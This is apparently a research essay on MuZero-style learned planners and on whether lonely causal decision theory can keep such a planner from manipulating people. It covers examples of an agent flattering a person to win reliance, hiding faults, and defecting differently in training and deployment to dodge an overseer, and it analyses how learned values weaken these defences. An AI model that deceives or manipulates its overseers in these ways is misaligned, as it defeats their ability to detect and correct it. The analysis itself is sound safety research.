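One model of a grid world lets the agent move diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid, yet it gives the correct value for every policy.

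If Π contains all deterministic policies, the best plan in the model is also the best plan in reality. If even one policy is missing, this is no longer guaranteed, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it. For MuZero, Π contains only the behaviour policy. Grimm and colleagues proved, for a simplified MuZero and under a smoothness assumption, that lowering its loss pushes the model towards proper value equivalence for that policy.

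The corridor from the first section shows how little proper value equivalence guarantees. Suppose the agent always steps right, and its model wrongly predicts a reward of 5 for leaving by the left end, where the real reward is 0. The model is still properly value equivalent for this agent, because the agent never leaves by the left end. The values it assigns to the agent's policy are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same as in the real corridor.

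When the agent plans from the left-hand cell, the policy prior determines whether the search finds the model's mistake. If the prior gives stepping left a probability of 0.001, and PUCT's constant *c* is 1.25, the bonus for that move is still below 0.01 after 50 simulations. The search never tries it, and the agent correctly walks right. With the same model but a uniform prior, the search tries the left exit within a handful of simulations, finds the imaginary 5, and sends the agent out of the wrong end.

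Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set by storing past versions of the policy with their value functions and adding a loss term that made the model fit those values too. This gave a small but significant improvement across the 57 Atari games. The added policies all came from the same agent's past, though, so the set remained narrow.

Theorists can get firmer guarantees by choosing a simpler behaviour policy. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies provable MuZero-style learning in a linear control problem where the data come from random actions. The learned values are those of the random policy, and the model doesn't predict actions because they are only noise. This avoids the difficulty of MuZero's behaviour policy, which is purposeful and keeps changing.

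### How the model does on other policies

The theory permits large errors on unfamiliar policies but doesn't show that they occur. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft; and the Atari game Breakout, where it bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained 30 agents each in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 in Breakout, although their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved each agent's network at many checkpoints during training.

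Their error measure leaves out the value network and tests only the model's rewards. For a state and a sequence of *h* actions, it compares the discounted rewards *u* that the environment gives with the rewards *r* that the model predicts:

$$\Big|\, \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} \big(u_{t+k} - r_t^{k}\big) \Big|$$

To evaluate a policy, they average the difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce, and then take the absolute value.

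For the agent's own behaviour policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The longest horizons tested were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, as far as the model was unrolled in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

They then took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, which He and colleagues think may be because the policy becomes more deterministic.

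No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so a model's errors on them may not matter. In a further test, He and colleagues used only policies that the agent had followed. They used the model from each checkpoint to evaluate the agent's policy from that checkpoint and from all the others. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own checkpoint. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later. The mismatch was weaker in Breakout over five steps, possibly because the policies' rewards don't differ much in so short a time. It was more pronounced over 50 steps.

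The model's errors about better policies matter most for planning, because a search can find an improvement only if the model predicts that it is one.

### Search without the learned prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the search's leaf values with random rollouts, in which the model simulates random actions from the leaf onwards and the search adds up the predicted rewards. Without the value network's estimates, the result depends more on the model. They then compared the learned model with the true one, and the learned prior with a uniform prior.

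With a uniform prior, search in the learned model was somewhat useful in Cart Pole, though far less than search in the true model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning in the true model did. In Breakout, planning in the learned model never beat the prior.

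He and colleagues also examined the imagined trajectories in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. When the search used the learned prior, it stayed closer to the moves the prior favoured, and the model predicted more accurately along those trajectories. Like AlphaZero's prior, MuZero's saves time by pointing the search at good moves, but it also keeps the search where the model is accurate, as in the corridor with the imaginary reward.

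The rollout test is severe for a learned model because random actions are unfamiliar to the model, which has to predict their results even when the rollout starts from a sensible leaf. The test also provides little evidence of how well the complete system plays. With its value network, MuZero's search did substantially better than the prior alone throughout training, and He and colleagues note that the value network may be partly responsible.

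They also caution against extending their conclusions to systems that add other training signals, such as reconstructing the observations, and suggest that these signals might help a model generalise when data are scarce. An earlier experiment gives limited support for this suggestion. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero to predict observations as well, which made the model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change its behaviour.

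### Planning in training and planning at decision time

Hamrick and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which uses of search help MuZero. The search improves the training targets, produces better games to learn from, and chooses moves when the trained agent plays. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, Go on a 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and several simulated robots. The table gives median scores across the tasks, on a scale where 0 is a randomly initialised policy and 100 is the full system.

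| Variant | Search for training targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step only | no | no | 46.7 |
| Learn | full | no | no | 68.5 |
| Data | one step only | yes | no | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | full | yes | no | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | full | yes | yes | 100 |

An agent that trained with search but then played from its policy prior without searching scored about 90% as high as the full system. In a separate comparison, search at decision time added 7.4 percentage points. It helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but only a little in most of the other tasks. With the budget raised to 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because the model's errors accumulate in longer searches.

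These figures point to a problem with controlling an agent by editing its search. By the end of training, the prior has absorbed most of what the search contributed, and in many tasks the prior alone is enough for good play. An edit that applies only at decision time comes after the ordinary search has already shaped that prior.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the planner with breadth-first search, which expands every action at one level before going deeper and doesn't use the prior. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value. This agent did much worse than one that followed its prior without planning. Across the tasks, any amount of breadth-first search severely reduced performance.

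The drop occurred even when the planner used the real simulator, so errors in the model can't have caused it. The value function was the only learned part still in use. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that its estimates are probably worse after actions the agent rarely takes, which the prior steers ordinary MuZero away from. This complements the result from He and colleagues, who removed the value network and still saw search fail without the prior. Breadth-first search differs from MuZero's search in more than its lack of a prior, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the prior's effect. But it suggests that a perfect model would not be enough to make search reliable without the prior.

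An accurate model also does little to help an agent in unfamiliar surroundings. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Ms. Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the real simulator helped somewhat, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would give.

### Why MuZero still plays well

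If the model is this unreliable, we need to explain why MuZero plays so well. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the finished system up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than its training searches, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which had the true rules. In Atari, more search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, but even much longer searches lowered scores only slightly. All of these searches used the learned prior, so they show that the model is good enough for action sequences the prior rates as plausible.

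Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) add another part of the explanation in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and three Atari games, along with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. The pictures became blurrier the further the model looked ahead. They were also worse for positions from the agent's earliest games, which it no longer saw in training. This fits what He and colleagues measured.

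But the search averages many distant values instead of relying on one, and in Go the average was much more accurate than the individual values because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Larger searches improved play in both board games and made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

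Averaging cancels errors only when some values are too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging over more steps barely changed the error, which Guei and colleagues take to mean that the values were consistently too high or consistently too low. Their measure compares the network's values for imagined states with its values for real observations, so it can show that the model has drifted but can't detect a mistake that the value network makes in both cases. If the network values a state according to what the agent usually does next, that assumption affects the value of every leaf, and averaging doesn't remove it.

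Some wrong values don't come from the agent's habits. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero's loss can teach wrong values when the model is stochastic, even if it draws each next state with the correct probability. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The model makes its own random draw, so half the time its state differs from the recorded one. The loss therefore pulls the values of both states towards 0.5.

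MuZero's own model avoids this problem because it is deterministic. It can predict a single hidden state worth 0.5, which is the right value before the toss. But Voelcker and colleagues point out that a planner built on a pre-trained language model would naturally be stochastic. More varied data wouldn't fix this error. They recommend a corrected loss for the model and an ordinary temporal-difference loss for the values.

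The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites He and colleagues when it cautions that MuZero's model may be excellent for the current policy and less reliable for very different ones. The later results make this problem look less serious for ordinary play, where the prior and the averaging both help, but they are much less reassuring about a planner that somebody has altered.

### Replacing one part of the planner

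MuZero's model, value network and policy prior are all trained on the same history of the agent's play, so the agent's influence on that data affects all three. The value network and the prior also reflect the agent's later choices. Because they share training data, the three tend to be reliable in the same situations, and each can mask errors in the others.

This makes it risky to remove the agent's habits from only one part of the search. A programmer might well start by replacing the learned prior with a uniform one, which contains no trace of past choices. In He and colleagues' version of the search, that change made planning fail completely in two of three environments. Supplying the true rules as well would remove the model's errors, but the breadth-first experiments suggest that the value network could still misdirect the search.

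Such failures also make an altered planner hard to test. If the agent stops doing something manipulative after an edit, the edit may have removed the incentive, or it may have sent the search into states where the predictions are more or less arbitrary. To distinguish the two, a tester would have to check the model and the values on the actions that the edited planner now considers, using data the original agent probably never collected.

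He and colleagues made these swaps in checkpoints saved during training, and Hamrick and colleagues made theirs in trained agents. Neither group trained the network further. Retraining with the new part in place would let the other parts adapt. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) describes an intervention of this kind in AlphaZero, which changes only the prior at the root during training and leaves the reward, network design and loss unchanged. This still alters the search targets and the states the agent later visits. In MuZero it would also alter the model's training data. A more even prior throughout training should make the model accurate over a wider range of actions, though the agent would probably learn more slowly. The retrained model and values would still be fitted to the agent's own behaviour, though with a different training history.

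## A planner told to ignore its influence, given a learned value and prior

The MuZero experiments swapped parts of a planner but kept its rule for comparing actions, which lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) changes. Shimi and Hubinger defined LCDT on small hand-drawn diagrams and suggested trying it on top of learned world models, but nobody seems to have published an AlphaZero-style search that follows it. Their definitions are precise enough to calculate what such a search would choose in small examples. In two of these, one about another person and one about the agent's own later choice, a learned value or a policy prior brings back the influence that LCDT removes.

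### What LCDT cuts and how it fills the gap

LCDT cuts the last arrow on every path from the agent's present decision to any other decision, so its causal diagram has to label which events are some agent's decision. Suppose the agent sends a message, a person reads it and decides something, and that decision affects the agent's reward. LCDT keeps the arrow from the agent's action to the message and cuts the arrow from the message to the person's decision. The agent still predicts that it can change the message, but not that doing so will change the person's decision.

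The person's decision now lacks an input. LCDT fills the gap with a fixed prior μ over the agent's own present action (call it the action prior, to keep it apart from the network's policy prior). Each possible decision *h* gets the probability it would have on average if the agent picked its action from μ:

$$\tilde P(h) = \sum_{a'} \mu(a')\, P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a'))$$

The notation do(*a'*) means that the agent takes action *a'*, whatever its reasons. With one other decision in the diagram, ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) and LCDT score an action *a* as follows:

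$$U_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(a), h]$$

$$U_{\text{LCDT}}(a) = \sum_h \tilde P(h)\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(a), h]$$

Only the weights differ, and under LCDT they are the same for every action. Shimi explains this by saying that the person already has some expectation of what the agent will do, and nothing the agent does can change it.

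The general idea predates LCDT. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor formalised Chris Olah's suggestion for a system that maximises its reward signal while ignoring one route to it, such as the source code of the program that computes the reward. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* adds that treating a quantity as independent of the action, when it actually depends on it, requires an implicit distribution over the agent's own actions. LCDT therefore needs an action prior. Averaging over that prior is feasible even with learned policies. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) computes such an average for the opposite purpose, to reward an agent for changing what another agent does.

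Shimi and Hubinger admit that it isn't clear how to compute the action prior, but they say it makes no difference in their test problems. By their account, it can affect the agent's choice only if the agent can influence some later event by a path with no other decision on it, and another agent that decides later also influences that event. They considered a variant with no such average, in which the agent assumes that everyone downstream will make the worst choice for it. They dropped it partly because an agent that paranoid would be of little use.

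### A person who may come to rely on the agent

An agent chooses between action A, which pays 1 immediately, and action B, which pays nothing immediately. A person then decides whether to rely on the agent, which is worth another 5 to it. The person does so with probability 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B. (B could be flattery or it could be good service. The arithmetic is the same.)

Ordinary causal choice gives A a score of 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 and B a score of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it picks B. With an even action prior, LCDT sets the probability of reliance at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, whatever the agent does. A then scores 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and B scores 2.5, so LCDT picks A.

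An uneven prior would give the same choice. If μ gives A a probability of *q*, reliance has probability 0.8 − 0.6*q* under both actions, and A stays ahead by exactly 1. The prior cancels out because the two rewards are added together. It matters when the value of reliance depends on the action. Suppose B also leaves better equipment behind, so that reliance is worth 8 after B and still 5 after A. With the even prior, LCDT scores A at 3.5 and B at 4, and picks B. With a prior of 0.9 on A, the scores are 2.3 and 2.08, and it picks A.

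Suppose an AlphaZero-style planner makes the original choice, using a tree that goes one step deep and stops before the person decides. In past episodes, the person relied on the agent after one in five A's, so the value network has learned a leaf value of 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the state after A. For the state after B, it has learned 4. The search scores A at 1 + 1 = 2 and B at 0 + 4 = 4, so it picks B, as ordinary causal choice does. The only decision in the tree is the agent's present one, so there is no arrow to another decision for LCDT to cut.

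A deeper tree helps somewhat. If the search continues past the person's decision and treats reliance as a fixed 50% chance, those simulations give A a value of 3.5 and B a value of 2.5. Monte Carlo tree search averages over all its simulations, and in this example B still gets the higher average if more than a third of them stop before the person's decision. In AlphaZero that share shrinks quickly, because the search runs the network on each position only once, and later simulations through that position go deeper. But wherever the tree ends, people usually have later decisions to make, and the leaf value includes the agent's influence on those.

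### Why the leaf value can't be split

Subtracting the part of the leaf value that comes through the person isn't possible from the number alone, because it doesn't contain enough information to identify that part. In another setting, with no people in it, the agent's action charges a battery, and the charge later earns 1 after A and 4 after B. LCDT cuts nothing there, so it scores the actions at 2 and 4 and picks B. The one-step search receives the same inputs in both settings: immediate rewards of 1 and 0, and leaf values of 1 and 4. But LCDT requires A in the setting with the person and B in the one with the battery. A procedure that uses only those four numbers must choose the same action in both settings, so it gets one of them wrong.

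A network with separate outputs for the two parts could avoid this, but someone would have to work out how much of each recorded return came through the person. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) address a similar problem in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They take a finished episode with several agents, ask how the outcome would have changed if one action had been different, and divide that effect between the agents' later decisions and changes in the environment. In one of their simulations, an AI recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can overrule it. For one episode where the treatment failed, they estimated an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10. They attributed 45.6% of this effect to how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the patient's condition.

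To do this, they needed a causal model of the whole system and an assumption about how chance enters it, which the recorded data can't confirm. They acknowledge that real settings often violate such assumptions. Even with a perfect model, the obvious measures of the two parts may not add up to the total.

The version with better equipment shows why the part of an effect that runs through agents has no single size. Switching from A to B raises the expected later reward from 0.2 × 5 = 1 to 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, an increase of 5.4. Changing only the person's response adds 3, and changing only the equipment adds 0.6. The remaining 1.8 arises only when both change. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the parts add up by measuring the environment's share in reverse, as what would be lost if only the environment went back to how it was. On average, this attributes 3 to the person and 2.4 to the equipment.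 Changing the equipment first would attribute 4.8 to the person and 0.6 to the equipment. A designer who trains a network to predict the part that runs through agents must therefore first choose a convention for dividing the increase.

### Preparing for one's own later choice

The other example has no people in it. The agent can prepare now, for a reward of -1. Later it can finish the job, for a reward of 10 if it has prepared and 0 if it hasn't. In past play, it prepared 5% of the time. After preparing, it finished 95% of the time, and it never tried to finish without preparing.

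LCDT cuts the arrow from preparing to the later decision. With past play as the action prior, the probability of finishing is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, whether or not the agent prepares. Preparing scores −1 + 0.0475 × 10 = −0.525 and not preparing scores 0, so the agent doesn't prepare.

To build this into an AlphaZero-style search, a programmer needs probabilities for the agent's later decisions. Taking them from the policy prior, which is already in the search and comes from past play, restores the link that LCDT cut between the present action and those decisions. This happens even if the programmer freezes the prior, because the policy network takes the state as its input and the state in the tree already reflects the present action. When the search steps into the prepared state, the network returns the probability of finishing *after preparing*, which is 0.95. Preparing therefore scores −1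 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, and the agent prepares.

A learned leaf value has the same effect. The prepared state has returned 9.5 on average, so a search that stops there also scores preparing at 8.5. An unmodified search that continues to the later decision scores preparing slightly higher, at close to 9, because with enough simulations it settles on the best later action.

This time the action prior changes LCDT's choice, because preparing and finishing are valuable only in combination. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of finishing is above 0.1. It is therefore risky to keep re-estimating the prior from recent play, because the agent's influence on its own data would then determine whether it ever makes plans of this kind. If it has prepared in more than about 10.5% of past cases, it will calculate that preparing is worthwhile and prepare again, raising that percentage. If it starts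 below that, it will stop preparing and the percentage will fall towards zero.

### The dispute over priors and kites

Shimi and Hubinger's post gives a more worrying version of this case, in which an LCDT agent might take the first step towards a paperclip factory because, under its prior, its later self is likely to continue the work. They suggest that describing which priors allow this would be a good start towards ruling out such plans.

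The commenter Steve Byrnes contrasted two priors. If the agent always assumes that it will do nothing after the present step, it won't start a plan that takes several steps. (In the preparing example, it scores preparing at −1.) But thinking also takes several steps, so such an agent wouldn't look anything up or reason a problem through, because it would expect to do nothing with the result later. If it assumes instead that it will go on choosing much as it does now, it can think, but it can also make long-term plans again. Shimi agreed with this reading and said he didn't know where the prior should come from. He accepted that the lost ability was a fair worry for agents that solve problems directly.

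Holtman also noted in the same comments that the definition doesn't say whether the prior may take earlier events into account. He sees this as a setting that designers could tune, trading less manipulation against more useful behaviour. His example, after a correction from Shimi, is a goalkeeper who learns from an agent's past shots. If the prior follows those past shots, the agent can gain an advantage by shooting where the keeper doesn't expect it. A random prior would remove that advantage. Shimi doubted that this counts as deception.

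Letting the prior depend on earlier events is useful. A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* wanted an agent that reacts to signs of a coming shutdown and limits the damage, without trying to influence the shutdown button. Evidence from before the present decision is safe to use because it doesn't vary with the action under consideration. The policy prior fails in the preparing example because it uses a state from after the decision. A programmer could easily miss this, because the same network call is harmless at the root of the tree but restores the cut link one step further down.

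Joe Collman objected to the cut itself. If a person is flying a kite and the agent considers burning it, LCDT requires the agent to treat the person's decision as unchanged. The agent must then predict that the kite is almost certainly gone and that the person is very probably still steering it. Collman argued that nearly any action with consequences changes what somebody can later do, so an LCDT agent would have to believe either that it affects nothing or that the world is in a contradictory state.

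Holtman thought the model would be weird but still usable. It might predict a person making kite-flying motions with a rope and no kite, but it would always produce a score. He warned that the score could be garbage if the cut pushes the model's inputs far outside its training data. This seems to be the most serious form of the objection for a planner with a learned model. MuZero's model was already less accurate for action sequences the agent rarely chose, and no training data includes a burnt kite that is still being steered.

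Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because it affects only the agent's decisions, not its learning. Collman replied that such an agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes its later self will act the same regardless. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm caused through its influence on agents in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to make an agent that is never deceptive, which is a weaker aim than making it safe. If such an agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where people can see and correct the behavior.

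A test problem in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* shows the intended behaviour. The agent can't tell whether it is in training, where defecting earns 1 and an overseer stops it, or in deployment, where defecting earns 4. The LCDT agent defects every time, so the overseer finds out early.

Learned leaf values undermine this defence. If hiding a fault led to better outcomes in past episodes, they will favour hiding it again, as they favoured flattery in the telephone example. Bad behaviour in training would then no longer reliably predict bad behaviour in deployment.

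Shimi and Hubinger also defend LCDT as mainly a tool for simulation. They would most like it to simulate HCH, an idealised procedure in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. An LCDT agent that aims to match HCH's answer can influence its own output without going through anyone else's decision, and it has no motive to make HCH easier to predict. Collman pointed out that an efficient simulation of people would probably contain parts that count as agents. In that case, the LCDT agent would misjudge any adjustment it made to its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. The defence also offers little to a planner that acts in the world and collects rewards there. Holtman expected LCDT to leave an agent with a "hugely impaired planning ability" on that kind of problem.

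### Possible repairs and what they cost

A designer could bring the search closer to LCDT by dropping the leaf values, averaging the policy prior over the agent's possible present actions, or learning the values in an edited model. The table gives the resulting scores for each example. Choosing not to prepare scores 0 throughout.

| Planner | A and B, with the person | A and B, with the battery | Preparing |
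|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal choice | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 8.5 |
| LCDT | 3.5 and 2.5 | 2 and 4 | −0.525 |
| One-step search, learned leaf values | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 8.5 |
| One-step search, no leaf values | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −1 |
| Learned leaf values, but the search continues to the agent's own later choice and uses an averaged prior there | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | −0.525 |
| One-step search, leaf values from an edited model | 3.5 and 2.5 | 2 and 4 | −0.525 |

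Without leaf values, the planner counts only the rewards inside its tree, much like Holtman's planner with a short horizon. It makes the same choice as LCDT in the person and preparing examples, but it does not charge the battery, which LCDT would have done. The loss is far greater in chess or Go, where there is no reward before the end of the game, so all moves look equally good until the search reaches a finished position.

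A longer search would recover some distant rewards, but the influence can then return through the learned model. MuZero's model predicts what follows each action, including people's responses if people are part of the environment. Holtman noted that a single node in such a model may represent the vases, the conveyor belts and the people together. Somebody would have to separate out the people before applying the cut.

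An averaged prior handles the preparing example as long as the search doesn't stop and use a leaf value first. To compute this prior for each later decision, the planner works out which state every alternative present action would have led to, runs the policy network on all of those states, and weights the results by μ. Thirty possible moves therefore require thirty evaluations instead of one. Collman's objection also applies again, because an option that exists in one of those states may not exist in another. Averaging the prior doesn't change the leaf values, so nothing changes for the person.

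A planner that actually follows LCDT would also play AlphaZero's games badly. Suppose it considers moving its queen to a square where an opposing pawn can take it. LCDT averages the opponent's reply over all the moves the agent might have made, and after most of those moves the pawn has nothing to capture on that square. The planner would therefore assign little risk to the move.

Of these repairs, only learning the values in an edited model reproduces LCDT's scores in all three columns. The nearest existing method is in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The paper marks part of the world's state, such as a user's preferences, as delicate because the agent should not use it as a means to an end. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. The default can come from simulating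 a trusted policy, applying a rule about how the delicate part usually changes, or freezing it as it is, but it must not depend on the action being evaluated. In the person example, an edited model with a fixed 50% chance of reliance gives a leaf value of 2.5 after both actions, so the one-step search picks A, while the battery keeps its ordinary values.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. The modified agent calculates as if the person stays put, so it takes the long way and earns 1. The researchers then made the modified agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which was now clear.

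Another test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations had this effect, so an agent can change users' preferences without any incentive to do so.

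Farquhar and colleagues say that designers need a causal diagram, at least a partial view of the delicate state, and a moral judgement about what counts as delicate. Experiments alone can't determine the relevant effects beyond a single time step, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions. The method also assumes that the agent will later follow the policy it now expects to follow. The method protects the person in the first example but leaves the agent's influence on its own later choices in place. To get LCDT's answer about preparing, designers would have to edit those choices as well.

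Edited values are also hard to combine with an AlphaZero-style training loop, because they are deliberately wrong as forecasts. In real episodes the later reward still averages 1 after A and 4 after B, so ordinary training on real results would pull the two values from 2.5 back toward 1 and 4. The designers would have to train the value network only on episodes from the edited model. They would then lose the simplest check on its accuracy, comparing its estimates with what happens in real episodes.

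Bootstrapping also fails, because LCDT gives the same state two different values. It values the prepared state at 0.475 while the agent is deciding whether to prepare, but at 10 once the agent is in that state and deciding whether to finish, because finishing is then the present decision and LCDT no longer averages over it. A network whose only input is the state can't return both values. If its training target includes the later search's value, as MuZero's does in Atari, the 10 will replace the 0.475. The network would need an extra input identifying the decision being evaluated, and a separate training target for each such decision.

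Even with correct edited values, the policy prior can keep the search choosing the action that earlier training favored. Suppose that training left B with a prior of 0.95 and A with 0.05. Dividing all returns by 6, the largest possible, gives edited scores of 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. Let the exploration constant *c* be 1.25 and let the search score an untried action as 0. If the first simulation goes to B, the search doesn't try A until the 79th. A search with 50 simulations therefore returns B every time, and training on its visit counts lowers the prior for A further. AlphaZero's random noise at the root might eventually get A its first visits. Otherwise the designers would have to reset the policy prior when they replace the values, and accept weaker play while the network learns a new one.

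## One-step learners in environments that respond to the learner

Learned leaf values bring later effects into a planner's choice. Setting the discount to zero as a precaution removes the later rewards, but an agent trained this way can still act as if it were investing in its own future, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Shimi and Hubinger cited these experiments when they chose LCDT over a zero discount.

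Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by driving away the readers it predicts badly. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner, even with ample capacity and training, would act on it no more often than chance. They worry that developers rely on incentives staying hidden without knowing what keeps them hidden, and then reveal them by making a harmless-looking change to the training method.

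### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the main test, the agent cooperates or defects at every step. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one, which it can't see.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −0.5. With a discount of zero, the agent is supposed to ignore the next reward and defect, so a learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation is harmless here, but it is an easy way to see whether the learner responds to an effect it was meant to ignore.

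Krueger and colleagues first tried REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it. It almost always passed when the discount factor was zero.

Q-learning did worse. With a discount of zero, the agent keeps an average of the rewards each action has earned and takes the action with the higher average, except that 10% of the time it acts at random. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

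The appendix suggests that this is less common. Ten of the 30 runs failed, and all of them needed a start that favoured failure. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5, and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, although the researchers have no proof that they would continue forever.

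### Why the two averages stay together

Suppose the agent's policy never changes and it defects with probability *d* at every step. The previous action was then a defection with probability *d* too, whatever the agent does now, so the expected rewards are

$$Q(\text{cooperate}) = -d \qquad Q(\text{defect}) = \tfrac12 - d$$

The gap is exactly 0.5 for every *d*. A learner that measured both actions under any single policy would therefore defect.

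The Q-learner's averages combine data from periods when it followed different policies. Krueger and colleagues explain that the agent's preferred action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so its current action tends to match its previous one. The averages therefore give extra weight to the two cells of the table where the actions match, which hold 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting.

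Some bookkeeping shows how strong this effect has to be. Let *d* now be the share of all past steps on which the agent defected, and *x* the share on which it defected right after cooperating. Switches in the two directions alternate, so it also cooperated right after defecting on a share *x* of the steps, give or take one. Reading the rewards off the table gives

$$Q(\text{defect}) = \frac{x}{d} - \frac12 \qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = -\frac{x}{1-d}$$

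A fixed policy has *x* = *d*(1 − *d*), which again gives the gap of 0.5. If the agent switches half as often, both averages equal −*d*/2 and the gap disappears. In the failing runs both values stayed near −0.07, which implies 14% defection and 86% cooperation, consistent with the observed range.

(Statisticians will recognise Simpson's paradox. Defecting is better within every period, but the agent collects most of its data on cooperating in good periods and most of its data on defecting in bad ones.)

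The tie also tends to restore itself. Suppose the agent has cooperated 870 times for an average of −0.0690 and defected 140 times for an average of −0.0714, so it prefers to cooperate. Then a random defection earns 0.5 and raises the average for defecting to −0.0674, so the agent now prefers to defect. Its next defection follows a defection and earns −0.5, which lowers that average to −0.0704, and the agent goes back to cooperating. The first cooperation earns −1, but this lowers the average over 871 cooperations only to −0.0700, still slightly above the average for defecting. From then on the agent earns 0 per step until the next random defection.

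The agent can also settle on defection. In that case *d* is 0.95, because random actions are cooperative half the time. The formulas for an unchanging policy then give −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating, and the paper reports −0.45 and about −0.92. To settle into the cooperative pattern instead, the agent has to cooperate often early on, which is presumably why the invented memory matters.

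This agent's code compares two numbers and takes the larger, with no reference to any later step. The agent's actions affect the data it learns from, and the numbers already reflect this self-influence when the code compares them.

### Does the cooperation last?

Economists have studied almost the same failure because they worry that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two Q-learners that each decide whether to put two dollars into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays 2 − *g* more, yet the simulated learners contributed most of the time when *g* was large. This happens because each learner seldom updates its estimate for the action it isn't taking. While both keep their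 money, the estimate for contributing stays at the level it had when both contributed, so they soon start contributing again.

Replacing the random steps with smooth equations, and assuming that both learners start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza found that cooperation can persist if the exploration rate is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

In Krueger and colleagues' game, cooperating lowers the current step's reward by half as much as it raises the next step's, which corresponds to *g* = 4/3. The limit is then about 0.29, well above the 0.1 they used.

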